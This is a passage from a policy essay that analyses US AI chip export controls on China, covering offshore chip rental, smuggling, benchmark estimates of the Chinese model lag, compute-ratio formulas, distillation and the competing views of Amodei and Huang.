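The rule depends on what the seller knows about the end user, and ownership is easy to obscure. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, November 2026) reported that one of the two was an Nvidia "preferred partner" with a Chinese parent. The other had changed its name after Washington blacklisted its Chinese parent. If a seller in the United States struggles to identify its buyers, a reseller in Southeast Asia will find it harder to trace each tenant's ultimate owner.

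BIS is also short of resources. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* notes that documented smuggling profits far exceed the agency's budget. Tighter rules raise those profits by making chips scarcer. Black-market prices for a rack of B300s had already jumped to $2.8 million before the November rule, according to Downing. So a rule that limits rental could increase smuggling, although smugglers would find it hard to replace a cluster of 250,000 chips.

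The largest legal gap is inside the United States, where, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres and use them from abroad. The chips are not exported because they never leave the country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would redefine exports to include remote access. BIS could then regulate cloud services in the United States as well as abroad and punish providers that failed to check their customers, though it would still have to write the regulations. The bill would also give the policy a stronger legal basis. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's current claims about the legality of past rentals as contestable, and operators may challenge them.

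American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists three other bills with support from both parties. The Chip Security Act would require better tracking of advanced chips, the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines and press allies to adopt them, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on chip exports into law. The AI OVERWATCH Act could restrict a president's freedom to permit sales such as those of the H200. Some lawmakers want to attach parts of these bills to the annual defence bill. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still described the Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act as forthcoming.

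### What leaky controls can show

Smuggled and rented compute together come to about 1.7 million H100e, more than a third of the compute available to Chinese firms in October 2026, based on Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling and the Institute for Progress's figure for rental. The share is rough because the two figures come from different sources and dates, but it is large enough to change how much anyone can infer from the record since 2022.

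Critics of the controls often cite strong Chinese models as proof that denying chips does not work. If Chinese labs built those models partly on rented and smuggled Nvidia chips, the models show that China could get around the controls, but not how well it would do without American chips. This is why Kimi K3 became an argument for tighter rules.

Strict controls would probably push China harder towards self-reliance than leaky ones do. A Chinese lab that can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has less reason to struggle with Huawei's software. If Washington closed that route, more labs would have to adapt their training to Huawei's Ascend chips, giving Huawei the kind of experience it lacks most. Leaks have therefore probably weakened both the damage that the controls do to Chinese AI and the push towards self-reliance. The effect on self-reliance was small in 2026, because Huawei could sell every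 chip it made anyway. It will matter more if Chinese factories begin to produce enough chips to replace the American ones.

### The case for managed dependence

Some opponents of strict controls would deliberately allow China some access to American computing power. Rhodium Group describes this as a bet that trades tighter controls for revenue and a Chinese dependence that Washington could later use as leverage. In one of its scenarios, the Trump administration closes the smuggling and unregulated rental routes but lets Chinese firms rent from the big American cloud companies.

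Renting chips to Chinese labs suits this plan better than selling them, because an H200 in Shanghai will work for years whatever the US government does, while an American cloud company can cut off a customer within hours. The company can also see who the customer is, how much compute they use and roughly what for. Chinese labs would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, and American companies would earn money that might otherwise pay for Huawei's next design.

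The usual reply is that Beijing pursues self-reliance in any case, as its resistance to H20 and H200 purchases suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Beijing can approve imports selectively, so it can buy American chips while it needs them and stop when Huawei can supply enough. On that view, managed dependence helps China through its years of shortage and ends when Beijing chooses.

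This reply explains Beijing's intentions better than it explains what Chinese companies do. Despite years of official pressure, those companies were still on course to get most of their compute from American-designed chips in 2027. Beijing has also tolerated large-scale rental abroad, perhaps because it brings in compute without reducing Huawei's sales at home. Chinese companies therefore depend on American technology for now, and Washington could probably prolong that dependence.

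It is much less clear that Washington could use its power to cut off access. A lab that trains a model on rented chips keeps the model after the lease ends, so a cutoff affects only the next one. Controlling the hardware also doesn't stop Chinese models from spreading. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American-built infrastructure gives those models a platform around the world. And each time Washington cuts off access, or threatens to, Chinese companies have another reason to stop depending on it. The November rule did this to every Chinese lab with a large cluster abroad, so any later offer of secure access to American clouds will be harder to believe.

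## From chips to models: why a large hardware gap gives a small model gap

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 4.6 million H100e in October 2026. Nvidia alone was on course to ship 23 million that year. Chinese models trail by much less than one might expect from those numbers. On most tests, the best of them match what the best American models could do three to eight months earlier.

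### How far Chinese models trail

One of the lowest recent estimates comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model (one that anyone can download), Raschka found the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 led with 368.

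A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October. The lag on that date was 52 days. An average over many months is steadier. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its capability index since January 2026.

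The US government's estimate is about twice as long. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied about two. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and combined them with a technique from exam design, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

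p = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly 13 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The individual results show why the two estimates differ:

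| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning, semi-private (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Moving software between languages, private (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek's model nearly ties on the first two, but both models score so close to full marks there that the tests can hardly distinguish them. It does much worse on tasks that its developers could not have seen or that take many steps. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that covers 17 benchmarks, similarly found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or some of the questions may have leaked into the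 training data.

The lag in cybersecurity is also longer than Raschka's figure. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 perform like closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a similar estimate.

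How Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 compared with American models depended heavily on the test. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking, at 40% lower cost. But Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the Axios article, found that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw into a working attack, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20. Raschka puts K3's general lag at 95 days when its weights came out, so America's lead had shrunk but not disappeared.

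### Unreleased models and real use

All these estimates compare publicly available models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), gives a record of the company's models that includes some it has not released. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the three unreleased models date from August, September and November, and the last is clearly stronger than Fable 5.2. OpenAI has also disclosed an unreleased November model.

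If American labs hold a model for three months before release and Chinese labs hold theirs for one, the true lag is two months longer than the public one. Outsiders cannot confidently make this correction because Chinese labs do not publish how long they hold their models. Raschka's comparison also leaves out Chinese models whose weights are private.

Benchmarks also miss some of what users care about. In October Willison noted that K3.1 Pro was second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's main index. But it came 13th in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people used AI agents for their own work, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). That ranking uses signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. Some of the 12 entries above K3.1 Pro may be versions of the same few American models, so 13th place may sound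 worse than it is.

Tests of hacking ability will soon become harder to interpret. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing it. A poor score may now reflect Moonshot's caution as well as the limits of its skill.

### Turning a compute ratio into months

A simple formula shows how a large ratio of compute can produce a short lag. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, whose own effective compute grows g-fold each year. After t years the follower has grown by a factor of gᵗ, and it reaches the leader's starting level when gᵗ = R. Therefore:

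lag in years = ln R / ln g

The growth rate g is hardware growth multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, so g is 15.6. If hardware did not grow, g would be 6, and if it grew 4.5-fold a year, g would be 27.

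| American compute as a multiple of China's (R) | Lag in months, g = 6 | g = 15.6 | g = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.4 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 13.0 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 25 | 21.6 | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 30.8 | 20.1 | 16.8 |

Raising R from 7 to 100 multiplies the American advantage in compute by 14 but the lag by only 2.4. The follower's compute grows exponentially, so each doubling of the advantage adds the same few months to the lag.

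A ratio of 7 is illustrative but plausible. With 4.6 million H100e on the Chinese side, it would put the American side at about 32 million, and Nvidia's 2026 shipments account for much of that. The formula uses the gap in installed compute, which is smaller than the gap in production.

The formula can also be used to estimate R from the lag. The eight-month lag CAISI measured corresponds to an R of between 3 and 9 over the same range of growth rates, while a three-month lag corresponds to an R of only about 2. So if the true ratio is near 7, CAISI's estimate is consistent with the formula, but Raschka's three-month estimate is too low. In that case, either Chinese labs get more from their compute than the formula assumes, or public benchmarks overstate how capable their models are.

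The most important assumption is that both sides know the same methods. Suppose Chinese labs learn each new method d years after American labs do, and a is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency alone. Then:

lag in years = (ln R + d × ln a) / ln g

With R = 7, a = 6 and g = 15.6, a six-month delay in learning about new algorithms lengthens the lag from 8.5 to 12.4 months. Keeping algorithms secret can therefore matter about as much as a large change in the number of chips.

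The formula also assumes that a method helps a small lab as much as a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes evidence that some methods save little compute in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. It discusses a 2025 paper that attributes most of the apparent progress in algorithms to a handful of these methods. If so, a lab limited to smaller runs would gain less from the same published idea, and its lag would be longer than in the table.

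Estimates of algorithmic progress vary too. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, put it at about 4.5-fold a year, which would raise the middle estimate of the lag for an R of 7 from 8.5 months to 9.5. R may also change. If American hardware grows faster than Chinese hardware, the lag gets longer every year.

### How methods spread

Kaplan writes that algorithms, more than chips, have driven the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A follower benefits from better algorithms only to the extent that it can learn them.

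Developers learn from published papers, from one another's open-weight models, and from seeing that something is possible. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024, but kept the training method largely secret. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, the same lag that Raschka finds for R1 on the index. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its training, so every other lab could build on them.

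Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why this spread does not remove the leader's advantage. More efficient training lets more developers reach a given capability (the access effect), but it also lets every developer do more with the compute it already has (the performance effect). Amodei relies on the performance effect when he argues that shared techniques leave the side with more chips ahead.

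Some methods do not spread at once. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic cannot see their data. If he is right, even other American labs, which can hire from the same pool of engineers, have not learned all of its methods.

### Distillation

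To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves the most compute on long, difficult tasks. A model that learns by trial and error may need hundreds of attempts at a hard programming problem before it finds a solution worth learning from. A stronger model can often provide a working solution at once, because its developer has already run that search. The follower therefore benefits from the leader's compute without having the leader's chips.

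A joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (November 2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms also help supply training data. The American labs that complain of distillation compete with the Chinese ones, and outsiders cannot easily establish how much distillation contributes to China's progress.

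Better evidence comes from what happened when distillation became harder. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective American safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, Zhipu was relying on distillation to stay on schedule.

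A lab that relies on distillation will always lag, because it can't copy a stronger model until that model is available. It can also copy only the kinds of answers it can collect. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results in hacking. This is unproven but plausible, since American companies' public models have safeguards against hacking requests, which would leave few good examples to copy.

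### Doing more with fewer chips

DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, is the best-known example of efficient design. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the Nvidia chips with slowed links. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and wrote software that moved data between chips while they were still calculating, so the slow links delayed the chips less. The training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. That figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments.

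V3 was remarkable for its low cost. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, finds that V3 was 9.8 months behind when it appeared, the widest gap the paper records. V3 therefore shows that Chinese labs could reach an older level of ability cheaply, as the formula would predict.

The 2026 models continue this trend. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion at a time, less than 4%. An ordinary model compares each piece of text with every earlier piece, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. 问舟 reports that Moonshot replaced some of the layers that do this with "sparse" ones, which make only some of the comparisons. Moonshot also built on K3 rather than training a new model from scratch, giving it much more reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, across hundreds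 of kinds of task.

Scarcity probably pushed Chinese labs to work harder on efficiency. But American labs also want to save compute, and they can read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods.

A country with few chips can also concentrate them. According to IT之家, McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. If a lab gets 40% of an H100's rated 16-bit speed, about 29,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is less than 1% of the compute available to Chinese firms. A lab whose methods were a year out of date would need about six times as many chips, or about 175,000. That is a lot for one company but under 4% of the Chinese total.

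This explains much of the small model gap. Chip controls would have to be extremely tight to stop every Chinese lab from assembling enough chips for one good training run. But the chips have to be in one place or well connected. A cluster at the new limit for offshore rental, about 760 H100s, would need more than ten years to complete that run.

### What more chips still buy

A lab with five times the compute can test five times as many ideas at the same scale, or test the same ideas at a larger scale, where it can detect the benefit of methods that only help large models. A Chinese lab can skip these experiments by waiting for others to publish the results, but then it learns them later.

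Labs also need compute to serve customers, and the two needs compete. Even with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes, so it takes at least 11 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips just to hold one copy in memory. Software can relieve some of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6 times, so a factor of about 1.8 came from something other than more hardware. Releasing the weights also lets companies elsewhere serve a Chinese model on their own chips. But Moonshot then gives up much of the revenue, and it still has to run the model itself during reinforcement learning, which requires generating enormous numbers of answers.

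Chinese developers have described these problems. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, complained at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that meeting customer demand used up most of his team's compute, while American labs could devote huge amounts to next-generation research.

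Developers have an incentive to blame a shortage for their models' weaknesses. But these statements are awkward to make in a country whose government wants companies to stop buying American chips, and they match what the labs have done. On 23 November 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, while GLM-5.5 was still unfinished. The Business Times reports that GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights and that the new limits on offshore computing could delay it until early 2027 or later. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models of 2 to 3 trillion weights. If so, efficiency has made up for much of the delay.

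However, chips alone are not enough to keep a model near the frontier. Amazon can buy as many American chips as it can afford, yet Raschka finds that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trails the frontier by 177 days, nearly twice the lag of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have chosen to use little of its compute on Ergo, but Moonshot still did better with far less hardware available.

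### Have the controls failed?

The controls have been in force for more than four years, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. If the aim was to keep China from building models close to the frontier, the controls have failed. But the small gap does not show that they have had no effect, because the formula gives a lag of less than a year even when one side has seven times as much compute, and part of the compute behind the Chinese models is American.

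The narrowing lag reported in some studies is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems. AISI found a narrowing lag in cybersecurity, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the general lag fell from nearly 10 months to between 2 and 3.5. But a lag in months gets shorter when progress speeds up, even if neither side gains on the other in compute. With R fixed at 7, raising g from 10 to 27 cuts the lag from about ten months to seven. Not every measurement shows a narrowing, either, as *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025.

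Alternatively, the gap might be even smaller without the controls. Suppose they have doubled R from 3.5 to 7, halving China's compute relative to that of the US. At the middle growth rate, this lengthens the lag from 5.5 months to 8.5. That three-month difference would be easy to miss, because estimates of the lag from different benchmarks differ by five months.

Moonshot's expectations are the most direct evidence of what tighter controls would do. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that if it loses all access to overseas computing, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer. If Moonshot is three months behind the frontier on the day of each release, it is nine months behind just before the next one, and six on average. With a year between releases, the average lag becomes nine months and the maximum fifteen, even if each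 new model is still only three months behind on release. Other Chinese labs could fill some of the gaps between Moonshot's releases, but many of them also rent chips abroad.

A complete cutoff would also lower the growth rate in the formula. If Chinese hardware stopped growing, g would fall to 6, and the lag for an R of 7 would rise from 8.5 months to 13. The lag would then keep increasing because American hardware would still be growing. Chinese chip production makes a complete stop unlikely, so the rise to 13 months is an upper limit on the initial effect.

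The evidence therefore suggests that the controls have kept the model gap wider than it would otherwise have been, probably by a few months. The main uncertainty is how much of the remaining gap depends on chips. If Chinese labs owe most of their recent gains to distillation, American companies could widen the gap by protecting their models better, whatever happened to chip exports. Zhipu's delay has both causes, and its sources did not say how much each contributed.

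Moonshot's next models should help settle this. On its usual schedule, a successor to K3 would appear around January 2027, but Moonshot could have trained most of it before the rental rule took full effect. The release after that, due in mid-2027, is a better test. If Moonshot has lost its offshore chips and still releases that model on time and within about three months of the American frontier, then compute matters less to the model gap than the company expected.

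## When the lead has to count: near-term denial against long-term substitution

If export controls widen the American lead at first but erode it later, whether they benefit the United States overall depends on how long Chinese factories take to replace the lost chips and whether the lead matters more before or after that.

### A simple model of the crossover

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that without controls, China has the AI chips it makes itself plus imports worth m times that output. With controls it has no imports, but its own output grows by an extra factor of (1 + b) each year, because Chinese chipmakers gain customers and state support. Yearly supply under the controls overtakes supply without them after t years, when (1 + b)ᵗ = 1 + m. Therefore:

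t = ln(1 + m) / ln(1 + b)

If m is 3, the crossover takes 7.6 years when b is 20% and 3.4 years when b is 50%. In both cases, the controls must raise Chinese output to four times what it would have been without them, which is a much harder test than whether output is growing.

Nobody knows m precisely. Nvidia's 95% share of the Chinese market before the controls implies an m of about 19. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives an early forecast of 2.69 million imported and 1.9 million domestic AI chips in China at the end of 2025, which implies an m of 1.4. But by then the controls were already keeping out the best American chips, and the forecast leaves out smuggled ones. Chinese customers accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year. The same share of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 would be 4.4 million, about four times what all Chinese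 designers are likely to supply, for an m of about 4. With b at 20%, the crossover comes after 4.8 years if m is 1.4 and after 16.4 years if m is 19.

The value of b is even less certain, because studies of earlier American restrictions measured patents, research budgets and company finances, none of which can be converted into a growth rate for chip output.

### Why the total stock crosses later

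A lab can use chips from earlier years as well as new ones. On the day that yearly supply crosses over, China still has fewer chips than it would have had without controls, because it received fewer in every previous year. Its factories then have to make up that accumulated shortfall. The delay depends on how fast Chinese output would have grown anyway, since rapid growth makes the early years a small part of the total. With m at 3, and counting only chips supplied since the controls began, the model gives these results:

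| Years until China has more compute with controls than without | b = 20% | b = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly supply | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Total stock, if Chinese output would otherwise double each year | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Total stock, if Chinese output would otherwise stay constant | 12.8 | 5.8 |

Some of the shortfall also disappears as old chips drop out of use. The Institute for Progress notes that labs have kept using earlier chip generations to train frontier models for roughly four years. If every chip went out of use after four years, the figures in the bottom row would fall to 9.5 and 5.2.

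### Why the crossover may never come

The extra growth has to last long enough to raise Chinese output fourfold. If the controls add 20% a year for five years and Chinese factories then reach a technical limit, the controls will have raised output only about 2.5 times.

The lack of EUV machines could impose such a limit, though probably not by capping the number of chips. Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Memory would run out long before production reached that level.

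The limit applies mainly to how good each chip can be. The model keeps m constant, which assumes that imported chips would improve no faster than Chinese ones. But McGuire expected the best American chips to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's best to seventeen times within two years. If the mix of imported and domestic chips stayed the same, m would grow by more than 80% a year, and even a b of 50% would never catch up. In his analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, he projected that even if Huawei made five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, its total computing output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

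American chips may stop pulling away that fast, and a crossover could then still come. Forecasts of technical limits can also be wrong. CSIS notes that in the 1980s many engineers thought printing chips with ordinary light was close to its limit, so IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-rays instead.

### Rhodium's scenarios for installed compute

Rhodium Group estimates how the gap in installed compute would change by 2030 under two American policies, assuming either slow or fast growth in Chinese chip production. The permissive policy lets Chinese companies rent chips from the big American cloud companies. The strict policy closes off remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales.

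| American compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese ramp | 2030, strong Chinese ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium finds that strict enforcement would double the ratio of US to Chinese AI compute in 2027, from 6 to 12. This is plausible given how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's AI compute. Ending those rentals alone would raise the ratio from 6 to nearly 10, before any action on smuggling or the H200.

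Whichever ramp occurs, the gap in 2030 is larger under strict enforcement. But critics argue that the policy affects the ramp. If strict enforcement causes the strong ramp and a permissive policy allows the weak one, the right comparison is between the bottom-right figure and the middle figure of the top row. Both are 5, so the two policies produce the same gap in 2030.

Rhodium treats the ramp in Chinese production as a separate variable and applies a weak and a strong version to both policies, so its scenarios cannot show whether tighter controls speed up that production. If the American side has 100 units of compute in 2030, the Chinese side has 20 with the weak ramp or 33 with the strong one under the permissive policy, and 6 or 20 under strict enforcement. The strong ramp therefore adds nearly the same amount under either policy, 13 or 14 units.

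Strict enforcement takes about 14 units away from China, roughly what the strong ramp adds. It would therefore shrink the American lead in 2030 only if it raised Chinese output by more than the difference between Rhodium's weak and strong ramps. Within this range, strict enforcement at worst leaves America with about the same lead in 2030 as looser enforcement would, and with a much larger lead in 2027.

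Results after 2030 could favour the critics. In the case where the policies tie in 2030, the gap falls from 12 to 5 under strict enforcement and from 7 to 5 under the permissive policy. If it kept shrinking at those average rates, it would be about 2.8 under strict enforcement and 4 under the permissive policy by 2032. Rhodium does not forecast that far, and a technical limit could slow China's ramp-up before then.

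These differences in compute are smaller when converted into months. At its middle growth rate, the lag formula converts a compute ratio of 12 into a model gap of about 11 months, and a ratio of 7 into 8.5 months. Strict enforcement would therefore add a little over two months to the American lead in 2027. In 2030, ratios of 17, 5 and 3 correspond to gaps of about 12, 7 and 5 months.

### Could the controls bite harder later?

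CSIS argues that the controls will become more effective over time, whereas the usual view is that they work at first and then fail. It says national chip totals matter less than whether one Chinese lab can gather enough chips to match an American one. In early 2025 CSIS thought China could already match the largest American training clusters, which had about 100,000 chips, by combining smuggled, modified and domestic chips. But if a single frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030, improvised clusters will no longer be enough.

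On this view, strong Chinese models in the first few years are little evidence of how the policy will turn out. The weak point of this view is its forecast that training runs will keep growing so quickly. For most of its 2026 models, Anthropic used no more compute per model than about 29,000 H100s could supply in 100 days. If better methods continue to hold down the size of training runs, Chinese labs may not reach the point where CSIS expects them to fall behind until well after 2030, if ever.

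### When AI speeds up AI research

The argument for acting early depends heavily on AI's ability to improve AI. Rhodium describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, labs use models to write code and optimise chips, as they have for years. At the other, models build their successors without human help, which Rhodium considers not yet possible but perhaps close. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation.

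Once models do much of the research, a lab with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Each model it builds is also a better researcher than the last. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds this way into an advantage in algorithms, and then into a durable lead in AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader takes 12 months to build one generation of models, and that each generation halves the time needed for the next. Two followers start three months after the leader. One works as fast as the leader, while the other takes twice as long over each generation because it has fewer chips.

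| Month in which each generation is finished | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22.5 |
| Follower with the same speed | 15 | 21 | 24 | 25.5 |
| Follower with half the speed | 27 | 39 | 45 | 48 |

The equally fast follower stays three months behind, but those months cover more progress over time. When the leader finishes its fourth generation, this follower has finished only two. The slower follower's lag grows from 15 months to more than 25. If the controls cause that difference in speed, a few years of controls could have a much larger effect than they would during steady progress.

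The result changes if methods leak. A slow follower that could copy everything within three months of the leader would be back in the middle row. The acceleration may also end before the leader gains much from it if experiments need more chips than either side can make.

Even a two-year lead ends unless the leader uses it to do something the follower cannot undo. Anthropic expects advanced models to speed up research in semiconductors and other fields, which could extend the lead into hardware. But Chinese labs could use their own models the same way. A model two years behind might still help SMIC improve its yields or design better machines, which would weaken the technical limits the controls depend on.

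### Amodei: slow China so that America can slow down

Amodei argued for controls before recursive self-improvement became a public issue, and the acceleration has made his case more urgent. In January 2026, he compared selling China the H200 to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). That May, Anthropic wrote that transformative AI would probably arrive by 2028 and that closing loopholes in the controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, in which case China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

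Since September 2026, Amodei has also wanted to use the lead to make AI safer. He wants democratic countries to limit how fast their companies improve AI, so that safety research can keep up. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with cooperation with China on safety and continued export controls. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a complete pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

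Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The current lead of three to eight months is too short to provide that time. At the same growth rate as before, the lag formula gives a 12-month lead if the US has about 16 times China's compute, which is close to Rhodium's most favourable figure for 2030. A 24-month lead requires about 240 times. Chip controls alone are therefore unlikely to produce a lead at the upper end of Anthropic's range. American labs would also have to keep their methods secret and prevent distillation, as Anthropic also proposes. Faster progress makes such a lead harder to achieve because a given compute ratio then corresponds to fewer months.

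His plan would also change what counts as success. If American companies spent a 12-month lead on safety work, the model gap would close even though the controls had worked as he intended.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that America cannot stop alone but finds the rest of the argument incomplete. He asks which capabilities America leads in, by how much and how long the lead would last. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when discussing China, that it will obey governments. He cites FP Analytics' warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage. Since TSMC makes the most advanced American AI chips there, an attack could destroy much of the lead the controls are meant to protect.

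Chinese critics object that Amodei wants cooperation and containment at once. One critic in Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is ahead of its American rivals and preparing to go public. A slowdown could help it stay ahead, and chip controls hold back cheaper competitors. Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic, which has already promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. His interests are a reason to test his claims about timing against other evidence, especially because outsiders cannot easily measure how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

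### Huang: no decisive moment, so keep China dependent

Huang publicly opposed slowing AI development two days before Amodei's September essay (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Rhodium places him among those who see recursive self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. If they are right, the contest won't be decided in any single year. A large gap in 2027 is then worth little more than the same gap in 2032, and America loses more in the long run than it gains at first from a policy that speeds up Chinese self-reliance.

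This argument holds only if AI develops gradually and tighter controls add enough Chinese output to outweigh the chips they deny. If AI develops gradually but Chinese factories stay limited by their machines, Washington can keep the controls for many years and give up little. If the controls do speed up Chinese production but AI becomes decisive in 2028, the extra chips come too late to matter.

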